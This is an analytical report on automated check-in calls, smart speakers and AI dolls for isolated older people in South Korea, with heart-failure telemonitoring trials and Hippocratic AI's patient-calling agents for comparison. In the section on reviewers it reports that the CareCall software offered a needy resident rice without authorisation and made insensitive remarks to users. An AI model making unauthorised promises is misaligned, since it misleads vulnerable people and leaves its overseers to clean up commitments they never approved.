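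Asia Economy reports that in Yangcheon, a district of Seoul, a man in his 70s whose vascular disease of the brain had flared up again told an automated caller that he wanted an operation. A visiting nurse went to see him and arranged the treatment. He had no family, so an emergency welfare fund paid the hospital and a city care service sent someone to accompany him. The software only recorded his request, and without the nurse, the fund and the escort, he would have been in the same position as the users whom Seoul's reviewers pitied but could not help.

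Yangcheon's calls probably do not come from Naver. The report does not name the district's supplier, but it says SK Telecom, a Korean telephone company, provided the system for most Seoul districts. Oh's *SKT Checks on Seoul Citizens with AI Call Service 'Nugu Bizcall'* puts SK Telecom's share at 76% of the city's 25 districts and counts three suppliers. Gangnam, another Seoul district, chose CareCall and planned to start with 850 households in December 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Gangnam-gu Partners with Naver Cloud to Launch Conversational AI Check-in Service*.

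### Alerts without a promise

Many of the users in Jo and colleagues' study were afraid of dying alone. One had signed up for check-up calls from a welfare centre, a health centre and a church. Two had a history of stroke or diabetes and were afraid of collapsing while alone. They wanted CareCall to recognise an emergency and call an ambulance automatically.

Naver designed its software to raise emergency alerts but not to actively send help. A developer explained that the company did not want to sign a contract promising to detect emergencies and then miss even one. care.coach's terms of service set a similar limit. The caution is reasonable, since no classifier catches every emergency and a weekly call can't detect what happens between calls. Automatic dispatch would also send an ambulance for every false alarm.

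Users may not know the limits of the service. A man who tells a friendly voice from the city government that his chest hurts may reasonably think he has reported it, and wait. If the reviewer has gone home, the man would have been safer without the call, because he might have rung the emergency number himself. Jo and colleagues recommend explaining clearly to everyone involved what an open-ended chatbot can and can't do. Users want friendly conversation, but in an emergency a scripted system that reliably connects them to help may serve them better.

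### Figures of speech and false promises

Chung Hae-jin, who supervises the service in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, told the New York Times that older people's remarks like "I'm so weak I'm ready to die" are a common cause of false alarms. The software can't always distinguish a crisis from a figure of speech, so staff follow up and often find the person quite cheerful.

A stricter classifier would reduce these alerts, but it would eventually miss someone who meant what they said. A follow-up call is a small burden by comparison. It is most useful when the reviewer knows how the person normally talks, as Seoul's reviewers could after two months with about two dozen users each. An official who covers several hundred people has to judge a remark knowing almost nothing about how the person usually talks. She is also more likely to develop alarm fatigue after many follow-up calls get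 cheerful answers, and to put off calling someone who needs help.

The fractured rib is a different kind of false alarm. The user really was in pain, in roughly the place the alert indicated, and the classifier worked as intended. Only somebody who knew about the fracture could tell that the pain was probably not from the heart. People with broken ribs have heart attacks too, and a quick look at the transcript would not settle whether this user was having one, though a phone call might.

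Reviewers also have to deal with what the software says to users. In 2022 it told one user that it hoped they would stay healthy so as not to burden their family, and it congratulated another who had just said they felt unwell. It invited users to go hiking or sing karaoke, although the example dialogues contained no such invitations. The New York Times reports that it later offered, without authorisation, to send bags of rice to a resident who was short of money. Someone at the municipality then had to find the rice or tell the resident that there wasn't any.

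The classifiers that Jo and colleagues describe screen for health problems, so an invented promise would probably not trigger an alert. A reviewer would find it only by reading or listening to a call that seemed normal. Social workers monitor all interactions, according to the New York Times, but it is not clear how closely. In Gyeonggi, one three-minute call a week to each of 5,000 users produces 250 hours of recordings, and listening to them all would take seven people working full-time. It seems more likely that staff look at every label and open only some of the calls.

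### When nobody answers

An unanswered call needs its own rule because it leaves nothing for a reviewer to read. The user may be out at the market or may have fallen. When CareCall launched in 2022, its dashboard flagged people who had not answered for two weeks in a row, which is a slow way to detect an emergency. Local governments can set faster rules. Gyeonggi Province's *Artificial Intelligence Chat Friend Asks About Welfare of Solitary Seniors* (2023) describes the rule for the province's CareCall service, and a Yangcheon official explained the district's rule to Asia Economy.

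| | Gyeonggi Province (CareCall) | Yangcheon district (probably SK Telecom) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat calls | Up to three attempts in all | Two more calls, ten minutes apart |
| If there is still no answer | Staff telephone the person | Staff go to the home at once |
| If that fails | Local welfare staff visit the home | If there is no sign of life, staff and the emergency services break in |

Under Yangcheon's rule, staff reach the user's door sooner, but they also go out whenever a user has left the phone at home. That is easier to sustain for the 200 to 600 households in the district's plans than for a whole province. Gyeonggi's extra phone call prevents many of these unnecessary visits, but someone who has fallen waits longer for help.

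In roughly its first two months, Gyeonggi's AI companion service for older people made 5,900 calls, of which 463, or about 8%, went unanswered. Staff followed up all the unanswered calls the same day, according to Asia Economy's *Gyeonggi-do, 5,900 Consultations in 2 Months for AI Elderly Companion Service*. Asia Economy's *Gyeonggi-do's 'AI Elderly Companion Service' Introduced in April Surpasses 5,000 Users* reports that the service had 5,012 applicants by June 2024. If the same share of them missed their weekly call, staff would have to call about 390 people a week, or nearly 80 each working day. At five minutes each, these calls would be almost a full-time job, not counting home visits or transcript review.

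### People who don't answer and people who don't talk

About 11% of the people in one study of CareCall, some 335 people, never answered a call. The study, *Who is left behind?* by Choi, Khor and colleagues, followed 2,990 people in Jeongeup, a rural area with many older residents and few carers. All had agreed to use CareCall, and each was due to receive 12 or 13 calls over three months. Their average age was 78, and about a third lived alone.

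People with lower incomes or more difficulty with everyday activities were more likely to be in this group, as were people who lived with others. Choi and colleagues did not find out why. Somebody who moves slowly may not reach the phone in time, and somebody who lives with family may see no need to answer. Under a rule like Gyeonggi's, a municipality's staff would have to ring all 335 of these users every week, and would soon expect to find nothing wrong. It would make more sense to visit them once, find out why they don't answer, and offer an alternative to those who need one.

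In the study, people who were older, lived alone or had more symptoms of depression missed fewer calls. How often they were in touch with family and friends made no measurable difference. The service therefore reaches many of the people local governments bought it for, though it reaches those in poor physical health less reliably.

Users who answer the calls may still say little that is useful. *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls*, a second study, by Khor and Choi, sorted 2,727 users in Jeongeup into six types, using three months of transcripts and recordings. The largest type, at 24%, answered reliably but spoke little. Another 12% spoke hesitantly, and 9% rarely responded. Only 31% belonged to the two types who talked at length or took part steadily in a positive tone.

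Users who say little are hard to oversee. The classifiers rely on words, so a person who answers every question with "fine" will look normal on the dashboard even when the answer is untrue, whereas a missed call would have led to a follow-up. Khor and Choi's analysis measured silence and emotion in the voice as well as vocabulary, so software can pick up more than words. Comparing each person's calls with their own earlier ones would be most informative, because a talkative person who suddenly says little may be unwell, while someone else may always have been quiet.

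Smartphone owners were less likely to answer the calls in the first study, but the more engaged types in the second study were more likely to own a smartphone. Both findings can be true if smartphone owners are out more or screen their calls, but talk more easily once they pick up. The first study also adjusted for age, health and income, while the second study's comparison between types apparently did not.

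### What the calls save

Naver (2026) published an estimate of CareCall's social value by researchers at Yonsei University in Seoul, who surveyed institutions that use the service and put the figure at ₩14.4 billion. Staff time saved on telephone calls accounts for ₩15.5 million of this, or about 0.1%. At the study's wage of ₩17,842 an hour, that is around 870 hours across all the institutions. Seoul's 14 reviewers would have worked more than that in four weeks. Some of the efficiency measures were small or even negative, meaning that work increased, so the survey gives little support to the idea that the calls free up much staff time. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults*, the registry entry for a trial with 400 participants, lists care workers' perception of AI among the outcomes.

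More than three quarters of the ₩14.4 billion comes from suicides and solitary deaths that the service supposedly prevented. The researchers multiplied the number of risks that institutions said CareCall had detected by the full cost of a death, which treats every detected risk as a life saved by CareCall alone. Some of those risks may have been people who said they were ready to die but turned out to be cheerful. The value of each case depends on lost earnings, so preventing a suicide is valued at ₩444 million in middle age and less than ₩6 million in the oldest group. About 16 middle-aged cases would produce the entire ₩7 billion for suicide.

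The researchers also compared regions with and without CareCall. They report that solitary deaths rose 44% less in regions with the service, but they compared only two provinces with CareCall and two without, far too few to separate its effect from other differences between them. Emergency-room visits by people over 60 fell by 9.2% in 43 districts that had adopted it, relative to 43 that had not. This comparison covers more places, but the effect is implausibly large. The researchers estimate that CareCall currently saves ₩27 million a year in emergency care, and would save ₩13.5 billion, 500 times as much, if a fifth of all Koreans over 60 used it. These figures imply that users were probably well under 1% of the older population in the 43 adopting districts (of 229). Even if CareCall had prevented every emergency-room visit by its users, visits by everyone else would still have had to fall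 by about 8%.

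## Korean smart speakers and AI calls: emergency centres and two trials

A weekly phone call is little use to someone who falls between calls. SK Telecom, which supplies the automated check-in calls in most Seoul districts, also offers a home smart speaker that can pick up a cry for help at any hour. It launched the speaker service, AI Care, in April 2019. Local governments give the speakers mainly to older people who live alone. Users can ask for music or the news, get reminders to take their medicine and chat. About 41,000 households were using the speakers or the company's check-in calls in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SKT's AI Care senior aid app wins trade ministry honor* (2026).

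### From a cry for help to an ambulance

A user in trouble says the speaker's wake word, "Aria", followed by "help me" or "emergency SOS". According to SK Telecom (2020), the speaker automatically alerts a control centre, whose staff check what has happened and contact 119, South Korea's fire and ambulance service, if they think it necessary. Happy Connect, a social enterprise, runs the main centre in eastern Seoul.

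Staff check an alert by phoning the user. Slides from Development Asia (2024) show three attempts to call back before a rescue. If the speaker misheard a remark, the user can say so and the case ends there. If nobody answers, the operator has to decide without further information. Asia Economy's *"Save Me" AI Speaker Saves Life of an 80-Year-Old Living Alone* describes a man who called out to his speaker because he couldn't use the phone. The centre rang him, got no reply and sent paramedics, and the hospital found a complex fracture. An unanswered check-in call usually leads only to another call, but an unanswered call after a cry for help is a good reason to send an ambulance.

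The speaker helps people who can talk but can't reach a phone or a button. Herald Business' *'Call 119'* reports that a man in his 80s in Daejeon fell out of bed and was badly hurt. His mobile was out of reach, and a relative with a hearing impairment couldn't respond, but the speaker picked up his call for help. Like a pendant alarm, it depends on the person to ask for help, so it can't help someone who is unconscious.

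In June 2021 SK Telecom and its partners agreed to help users register with the fire agency's "119 Safety Call" database, Koo reports in *"Aria, Save Me" SKT AI Care Saves 100 Seniors*. The database holds people's chronic illnesses, medicines and relatives' phone numbers, so an ambulance crew can find out that a confused patient has diabetes even if he can't tell them.

### Who answers at night

SK Telecom presented the speakers as a way to cover the nights and weekends when care workers are off duty. According to Asia Economy's *Calling 119 after shouting 'Save Aria'... AI Care Saves 23 Elderly People*, the calls in 2020 went to the Seoul centre and, at night, to ADT Caps, a private security company. Local arrangements varied, and in one county, Asia Economy reports, a care manager took the calls during the day and they went straight to 119 at night. The county therefore does not have to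 pay night staff, but the ambulance service has to deal with the false alarms.

Happy Connect later took on round-the-clock monitoring. It was doing this in Daegu in 2023, according to Asia Economy's *SKT and Daegu Metropolitan City Support Isolated Households with AI Speakers*. The Korea Times lists Happy Connect and the security company SK Shieldus, which uses the ADT Caps network, among the partners in the current 24-hour service.

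About 74% of calls for help come between evening and early morning, roughly three times as many as between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., according to Asia Economy's *"Save Aria" SKT Surpasses 500 Emergency Care Rescue Cases*. Most of this difference arises because the night period is longer. If the other 26% of calls came in those eight daytime hours, the hourly rate during the other 16 hours was about 1.4 times as high. Still, a service that sent calls only to officials working office hours would leave most of them unanswered until the next working day.

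### How many calls are emergencies

SK Telecom has published running totals since the first year. It compiled the 2021 figures together with the National Fire Agency.

| Period | Users or households at the end | Calls for help | Rescues by 119 | Rescues as a share of calls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 to April 2020 | About 3,200 | 328 | 23 | 7% | SK Telecom |
| April 2019 to May 2021 | Over 11,000 | 1,978 | 100 | 5% | Koo |
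| April 2019 to early May 2023 | About 17,000 | About 6,000 | Over 500 | 8% | Asia Economy |
| April 2019 to November 2026 | About 41,000 | Not given | 1,661 | Unknown | The Korea Times |

Between the 2021 and 2023 counts there were about 4,000 calls and 400 rescues, or one rescue per ten calls. In the Berlin alarm system, only about 1% of alarms were emergencies in which the person needed help. People may say "Aria, help me" by accident less often than they lean on a button. But "rescue" here covers any case in which 119 took the person to hospital or otherwise helped, including some less serious ones. Koo reports that of the people in the first 100 rescues, 5% had life-threatening conditions, such as a heart attack or a perforated colon, 81% had other medical problems, such as sudden abdominal pain, 11% had falls or similar accidents, and 3% were people with depression whom responders visited.

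Some of the calls that did not lead to a rescue were probably not false alarms, but came from people who needed a nurse, a neighbour or a few minutes of reassurance. SK Telecom doesn't publish a breakdown. Its totals also can't include people whose calls for help the speaker didn't recognise.

About 4,000 calls in two years, or five or six a day, is a small number for a national service. If the service averaged 14,000 users over that period, each user called about once every seven years and needed a rescue about once every 70 years. At that rate, even if all 41,000 households had speakers, they would make only about 16 calls a day.

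SK Telecom's announcements do not give the number of operators. With so few calls, many local governments can share the cost of one round-the-clock centre. Operators are also less likely to develop alarm fatigue when about one call in ten leads to a rescue.

### Watching for silence and low mood

The centre's staff also look for trouble that users don't report. In an Associated Press report carried by Daily Sabah (2020), the enterprise's director, Hwang Seungwon, looks through charts and maps of what thousands of older people ask their speakers, and staff watch for search words that suggest growing loneliness or insecurity. Software also picks out expressions of isolation and depression, and the service puts the users who voice them in touch with visiting nurses or counsellors. The Korea Times reports 2,316 counselling sessions by November 2026, compared with about 800 in May 2023.

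In Seodaemun, a district of Seoul, a care manager from the district office also telephones anyone who has not talked to the speaker for a long time and visits if necessary, according to Asia Economy's *Seodaemun-gu AI Caregiver Project Plays a Vital Role in Supporting Vulnerable Groups*. The island province of Jeju gives users a speaker and two automated calls a week, and dedicated staff monitor the conversations (Smart City Korea, 2024).

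These checks may take much more work than the emergencies. Asia Economy's *Seongdong-gu Protects Lives in Crisis Situations with Artificial Intelligence (AI) Speakers* gives totals of 18,822 welfare checks, 218 counselling referrals and 312 emergency calls for Seongdong, another Seoul district, or about 60 welfare checks for every emergency call. Some of the checks may be automatic, but even if staff made only one in ten, they made about six for every emergency call.

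### The Hyodol doll

Hyodol is a talking doll with the personality of a young child. Local officials give it to older people who live alone, and by June 2026 there were close to 15,000 in South Korea, according to TaiwanPlus' *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company*. The doll reminds its owner to eat and take medicine. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) reports that the doll notifies family members if its sensors detect an emergency, and that users agree to share recordings about sleep, meals and pain with welfare workers. Hyodol has also connected its system to Happy Connect's emergency monitoring, according to Venture Square's *SK Happy Connect and Hyodol, Emergency Control System Linkage*. If the local government has arranged it, an alert may reach both a relative and an operator in a control centre. Without a clear rule about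 who acts first, each could assume the other is dealing with it.

Care workers in Guro, a district of Seoul, told the magazine Rest of World that maintaining the dolls had increased their workload but was worth it, according to Slap My Bot's *Bury me with my Hyodol*. One owner went without his doll, and therefore its monitoring, for a month while it was being repaired. He told the Korea Herald, in an article reprinted in Dawn, that he felt empty.

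### The Pyeongchang trial

Jang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, tested SK Telecom's speaker and automated calls together in Pyeongchang, a rural county. They looked for people with early or mild frailty who lived alone or had low incomes, and enrolled 100 people for six months. The participants' average age was 76, and about two thirds lived alone. One of the six authors works for SK Telecom, but the company had no part in the design or analysis.

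Every day the speaker asked a few simple questions at a time the participant had chosen. An automated system also phoned each participant five times over the six months to ask about health, anxiety and everyday activities. Different people handled the three kinds of alert.

| Signal | Who dealt with it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The participant said "Help me" | Operators at a private security company, who could send an ambulance | Day and night |
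| No answer to the speaker's questions for three days | Health-centre staff, who rang the participant or family carer | Working days |
| Worrying answers in an automated call | Health-centre staff, who advised a visit to a clinic | Once a month |

The security company responded around the clock, but only to people who could call for help. Someone who answered the speaker on Wednesday morning and had a stroke that afternoon might not be able to say "Help me". If not, the system would flag the silence on Saturday, and staff would see the alert on Monday, five days after the stroke. Participants could choose a different waiting period, but a shorter one would lead to more unnecessary calls to people who had gone away for the weekend.

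The trial's main measure was the burden on family carers, which fell from 17.1 to 16.2 on a scale from 0 to 88. A change this small could easily be chance. The carers had little burden to begin with, so there wasn't much room for improvement. On one of the 22 questions, they felt less strongly that their relative depended on them alone, and the average answer fell by 0.43 on a five-point scale (*p* = 0.003). But when 22 questions are tested separately, about one should pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The strictest common correction divides 0.05 by 22, which lowers the threshold to 0.0023, and the result just misses it.

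Participants' depression scores fell from 5.7 to 4.0 out of 27, and their anxiety scores fell from 3.0 to 2.2 out of 21. One measure of quality of life improved slightly, and another barely changed. There was no control group, so the speaker may not have caused any of these changes. Health-centre staff visited every home to install the equipment and teach people to use it, and a visit and a phone number to ring might be enough to cheer up an isolated person.

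Most participants in Pyeongchang kept using the speaker, typically on 184 of 214 days. Everyone still in the study answered the automated calls in every month but the fifth, when 92% did. In Jeongeup, by contrast, about 11% of the people Naver's system called never answered. But the Pyeongchang participants had only five calls to answer, and 250 of the 556 people who met the initial criteria had refused to join.

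The emergency function went off three times, all false alarms in which the speaker had misinterpreted what someone said. Nobody in the study had an emergency that needed a response. That isn't surprising, because 100 people over six months add up to only 50 years of use, and SK Telecom's national rate is one rescue in about 70 years of use. The trial therefore can't show how often the speaker would detect a real call for help.

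Jang and colleagues consider it a strength that the programme relies less on staff than ordinary remote care does. But they measured only the burden on relatives, not the hours spent by health-centre staff, who installed the speakers, fixed faults, phoned people who had gone silent and read the results of the calls. A county that wanted to offer the programme to 2,000 people would need to know those hours.

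### The Seoul National University trial

A larger trial at Seoul National University could give better evidence on loneliness and staff workload. It recruited people aged 65 and over from South Korea's public care service for older people. According to Asia Economy's *SKT Enhances Customized Elderly Care Services with AI Technology*, the service had about 30,000 care workers and 2,000 social workers for 500,000 clients in 2023, which is about 17 clients per care worker. SK Telecom agreed that year to pilot its automated calls in the service, partly to reduce the number of check-up calls care workers make.

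According to the ISRCTN entry, the researchers randomly assigned people to 12 weeks of usual care, with or without automated calls. Usual care includes home visits and telephone check-ups by staff. The group with automated calls also received two calls a week from a large language model on SK Telecom's platform. In each call, the software asked one to three questions, drawn at random from eight topics such as meals, sleep, medicines and mood, and the person could also talk about other things. If nobody answered, it tried again up to three times. Four welfare centres took part, and 400 people enrolled, above the target of 294.

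The main outcome is loneliness. The researchers also asked care workers about their workload, stress, job satisfaction and burnout before and after the 12 weeks. The trial was due to finish in March 2026. The registry had no results in May 2026, and the team intends to publish them by the end of March 2027.

Participants were randomly assigned to receive the calls, so a difference in loneliness between the groups would be much stronger evidence than the before-and-after scores from Pyeongchang. The trial is registered as double-blind, but participants know whether they are getting automated calls twice a week. Some may report feeling less lonely because they think the calls should have helped.

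The results on workload will be harder to interpret. The researchers assigned the older people to groups, not the care workers, so one worker may have some clients who get the calls and others who don't. Any time the calls save would then be a small part of her week. Care workers may say they feel less pressed because software also checks on their clients, or more pressed because it brings up problems they have to deal with. Participants also kept their usual visits and check-ups, so the trial can't show what would happen if a welfare centre cut its own phone calls and relied on the software.

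The effect also depends on who reads the answers, and the registry entry doesn't name a reviewer or a responder. If half the 400 participants received the calls, the software made about 4,800 calls over the 12 weeks. If 2% of them raised an alert, the four centres together would receive 96 alerts, or eight a week. A centre could easily handle its share if someone was assigned to the job. Otherwise, the alerts would probably go to the care workers whose workload the trial is measuring.

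Nobody has yet shown that these calls and speakers reduce care workers' workload. Naver's survey found only a small time saving on telephone calls, the care workers in Guro reported extra work from the dolls, and the Pyeongchang study left out staff hours. Care workers in the Seoul trial answer questions about their workload, but there is no control group of workers to compare them with. The trial's 12 weeks may also be too short, since staff who are still learning a system often spend more time on it than they save.

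### When the software mishears

Every alert from a speaker or a call depends on software that turns speech into text, and such software makes more mistakes with people who have dementia. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa, such as a request to turn on the bedroom light. Thirty had normal cognition, 28 had mild cognitive impairment and 25 had dementia. The researchers compared transcripts from two versions of Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, with transcripts made by people.

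The researchers measured the word error rate, the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. After they adjusted for age, education and other differences, the rate was 0.14 higher for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition, or about 14 more errors per 100 words. They found no measurable difference between people with mild impairment and people with normal cognition, although an earlier study cited in the paper had found rates of 0.27 and 0.22 respectively.

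People with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly than the others. Loudness, voice quality and the share of time spent pausing helped predict how well the software performed. Many voice systems also wait only a fixed time for an answer, so they may cut off someone who speaks slowly.

Suppose the software gets 90% of one woman's words right and 76% of another's, a gap of 14 points, and it must recognise all three words of "Aria, help me". If its errors are independent, it will succeed 73% of the time for the first woman (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 44% for the second. Real smart speakers may do better, because engineers can tune them to a few emergency phrases and users can try again. But if a quiet voice or a noisy room caused the first failure, the second attempt may well fail too.

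The study is a limited guide to South Korea because it used English speech and models small enough to run on a laptop. The larger of the two models narrowed the gap, so the best current software may do better. But the conditions were easier than in an emergency. Participants read prepared sentences, and the researchers left out four people with severe impairment, who had struggled to read them in full. Someone lying on the floor at home may be in pain and some distance from the smart speaker, and has to remember the phrase.

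When the speaker wrongly detects a call for help, an operator rings the user, apologises and logs a false alarm. Pyeongchang's researchers could therefore count three such errors. They had no similar way to count real calls for help that the speaker missed, because those send no alert to the centre and leave no trace in the records.

The people whose speech the software interprets least reliably are also among those most likely to need it. In the Cambridge study of people over 90, those with severe cognitive impairment had much higher odds of lying on the floor for a long time after a fall. Raising an alert when someone doesn't reply offers some protection, but the alert may take days to trigger. It can also fail if the system counts any sound as a reply, because a muddled answer to the morning question would then prevent the alert, even though it shows only that the person was awake.

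Neither trial provides much evidence about this group. Pyeongchang excluded 59 people because of cognitive impairment and 128 because of poor hearing, and the Seoul trial excluded anyone whose cognitive impairment made communication difficult. Some Pyeongchang participants had lower scores on a short memory test, but they could all use the speaker. Local governments are less selective. Gwanak, a district of Seoul, lends speakers for a year to people with mild dementia, including some who live alone, according to Asia Economy's *Gwanak-gu Resolves Dementia Patient Care Gaps with 'AI Speaker Smart Home Care'*.

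Cohn and colleagues suggest adapting the software to each person's voice, giving people more time to speak and letting a human correct the transcripts. Human correction is too slow for an emergency unless someone is already on duty, as SK Telecom's operators are at all hours. The speaker could pass them any sound that might be a call for help, much as the prototype alarm in the first section did with unclear answers. The centre receives about 16 calls a day nationwide, so it could take several times that number of false alarms before operators had trouble keeping up. Once a month, a care worker could also ask each user to say the emergency phrase from the armchair, the bedroom and the bathroom floor, and check that the centre receives it.

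## Automated calls to patients: handing over to nurses and doctors

Operators at SK Telecom's centre can send an ambulance at any hour, but the Korean studies can't show whether a staffed response keeps people alive or out of hospital. Research on heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, comes closer to answering this. Fluid often builds up for days before the patient needs an ambulance, and a doctor who notices rising weight or breathlessness in that time can adjust the patient's medicines.

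Two large randomised trials tested remote monitoring for people with heart failure. In the American trial, Tele-HF, patients phoned an automated system every day and staff at their cardiology practice read the answers. *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) found no benefit. In the German trial, TIM-HF2, home devices sent daily measurements to a medical centre with doctors available day and night. *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018) found that monitored patients lost fewer days to death and unplanned hospital stays, and fewer of them died.

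| | Tele-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,653, median age 61 | 1,538, mean age 70 |
| Follow-up | Six months | About a year |
| Daily data | Symptoms and weight, entered on a telephone keypad | Weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm and blood oxygen, sent by devices |
| Adherence | 14% never called; by week 26, 55% of the rest called at least three times a week | 97% sent data on at least 70% of days |
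| Reviewers | Staff at 33 cardiology practices | Four doctors and five nurses at one centre |
| Hours | Weekdays, except holidays | 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. every day, with two doctors on call at other times |
| Main outcome, monitored v. usual care | Died or returned to hospital: 52.3% v. 51.5% | Days lost per year: 17.8 v. 24.2 |
| Deaths, monitored v. usual care | 11.1% v. 11.4% | 8% v. 12% |

### What the staff did in each trial

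Tele-HF's system resembled a simple check-in call. It asked set questions, and certain answers raised an alert, but nobody read the answers at weekends. The practice had to contact every patient whose answers raised an alert and document what it had done. Staff at Yale University followed up with practices that left no record.

Chaudhry and colleagues worried that patients would put off seeking help because they believed their answers had already alerted a doctor, so the researchers told them to ring their clinicians directly about anything urgent. Users of Naver's CareCall might put off seeking help for the same reason.

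Nurses at the German centre interviewed every patient by phone once a month, and staff contacted anyone whose data did not arrive within 24 hours. Software ranked patients by risk using daily readings and a blood test. Patients also had a mobile phone for calling the centre in an emergency.

During the trial, the centre's staff changed patients' medication 3,546 times, but sent patients to an emergency department or arranged an unplanned admission only 100 times. Koehler and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the benefit to timely changes in medicines, especially diuretics, which remove excess fluid. If they are right, patients gained most from frequent small corrections by staff who could prescribe. Seoul's CareCall reviewers had less authority to act and could not arrange a lunch delivery.

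In TIM-HF2, monitoring 28 patients for a year prevented about one death. The effect on days lost was similar for patients older and younger than 73. However, the statistical evidence is only moderately strong, because the 95% confidence interval for days lost ran from a 35% reduction to no reduction. Quality of life did not measurably improve.

The trial also showed that a study of monitoring can easily miscount hospital stays. When the researchers checked insurance records, they found 262 admissions that nobody had reported, 248 of them in the usual-care group. Staff often hear about hospital stays from the patients they speak to, while stays in the other group go unnoticed. If a trial of an AI companion relied on reported admissions, it could therefore make the companion look harmful.

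### Why the contrast is not proof

The two trials are consistent with the idea that the response matters more than the data, but they differed in too many other ways to prove it. Tele-HF enrolled people within 30 days of a hospital stay, when relapse is common, while TIM-HF2 accepted anyone admitted in the past year and excluded people with major depression. Tele-HF's patients typed in their weight as a whole number, according to *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure*, so someone could enter yesterday's figure without stepping on the scales. But TIM-HF2's scales sent the weight automatically, and its patients also recorded their heart rhythm.

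However, Tele-HF's patients were taking fewer of the recommended heart medicines when they joined, which should have given their doctors more room to improve treatment.

An earlier German trial, TIM-HF, is a stronger reason for caution. Its centre was also staffed around the clock, but the trial found no difference in deaths, according to *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024), a review co-written by the leader of both German trials. A staffed centre was therefore not enough by itself to reduce deaths. The researchers then looked for the kinds of patients who seemed to have benefited and designed TIM-HF2 around them, so choosing the right patients may have mattered as much as the staffing.

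Spethmann and colleagues also describe a German trial, OptiLink HF, in which implanted heart devices sent an alert when fluid built up in the lungs. About 24% of the alerts never reached the doctors. In 40% of cases, nobody contacted the patient, contact came after the limit of two working days, or the patient did not get suitable treatment. The trial found no benefit overall. A later analysis suggested that patients did better when doctors received their alerts and handled them properly, but practices that answer alerts promptly may also give better care in other ways.

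In another German trial, INH, specialist nurses phoned patients, asked about their symptoms and measurements, and advised them on treatment. The trial collected no data automatically. It found no difference between the groups in its combined measure of deaths and readmissions, although fewer patients died in the group that nurses phoned.

A more direct test would give similar patients the same devices and randomly assign them to a weekday or round-the-clock response. Until someone runs that test, these trials justify doubt about any companion whose supplier has arranged the calls but not the response, but they don't show that every older person who lives alone needs a doctor on call.

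### AI agents that phone patients

Patients in Tele-HF answered fixed questions by pressing keys. Newer systems hold a spoken conversation and can transfer the patient to a nurse during the call. Hippocratic AI, a company in California, supplies such agents to American health systems and health plans. The agents check on people with chronic illnesses, help patients prepare for procedures and deliver normal test results.

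*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company, describes how its system, Polaris, works. One language model talks to the patient while more than 30 others check for particular risks, such as an overdose, a worrying blood-pressure reading or a medicine that is unsafe for someone with the patient's condition. Some of these models decide whether the case needs a person. The company uses several models because a single one may lose track of details in a long conversation.

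According to Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust*, the agent transfers the patient to a human nurse in real time if it detects any red flag or the patient asks for a person. In practice, some calls go straight to a person, while others wait up to 24 hours for a review. Hippocratic AI (2026) also describes agents at Advocate Health, a health system, that listen for signs of depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. These agents can connect a patient to the American Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, and in testing the connection took under 30 seconds.

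An immediate transfer provides the live oversight that CareCall lacks, but only if a nurse is free to pick up. In June 2025, 3.4% of connected calls led to a transfer or a review within 24 hours. By August, after changes to the system, this had fallen to 0.77% of connected calls, including 0.26% that were transferred immediately. WellSpan, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, used one of these agents for nearly two million conversations in 13 months, or about 5,000 a day. Its staff would have had about 170 cases a day at the June rate and 39 at the August rate, including 13 immediate transfers.

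Mukherjee and colleagues present the drop as a reduction in unnecessary escalations, which could otherwise overwhelm staff. They may well be right, but escalations would also drop if the system were missing more patients who needed help.

An agent can also send a clinician a written summary instead of transferring the call. In *Talk2Care*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) built an early system in which older people described a health concern to a voice assistant and a clinician later read the main points on a dashboard. This suits less urgent concerns, such as a sore shoulder after surgery, better than urgent ones such as chest pain.

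### How the company counts errors

Mukherjee and colleagues report a 99.9% "no-error rate" on real calls. They put the error rate for escalation decisions at 0.07% and class all these errors as harmless. American doctors and nurses judged the calls.

These percentages look reassuring partly because few calls need a human. If the 0.77% of calls escalated in August were exactly the ones that needed it, software that never escalated anything would still have been right on 99.23% of calls. If the 0.07% is also a share of all calls, there were seven errors and 77 escalations in every 10,000 calls. The system missed nobody if all seven errors were needless transfers, but if all seven were patients it failed to transfer, it missed about one in 12 of those who needed a person (7 out of 84). A single error rate can't distinguish between these possibilities, so a hospital choosing a system would need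 to know its sensitivity.

Before using the system with patients, the company tested it on clinicians who pretended to be patients. In the largest test, 6,527 nurses and doctors held 306,965 conversations with it. They flagged anything that seemed unsafe, the company's nurses reviewed the flags, and independent doctors settled the difficult cases. The final version gave correct advice 99.58% of the time, and 0.08% of its advice could have caused minor harm. But the reviewers looked only at what the testers had flagged, so an error that a tester missed would have counted as correct.

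Test calls are useful because the tester knows the right answer. A nurse who pretends to have stroke symptoms can tell at once whether the agent missed them. After a real call, nobody knows what the agent missed unless someone follows up with the patient.

Test calls are easier than real ones in other respects. A nurse playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and how to describe them. Real patients answer indirectly, trail off or talk over a television. Mukherjee and colleagues trace many apparent errors of reasoning to words the system misheard, and report a 7.3% error rate for recognising medical speech on real calls. An auditor who read only the transcript would see the same wrong word and might judge the agent's reply sensible.

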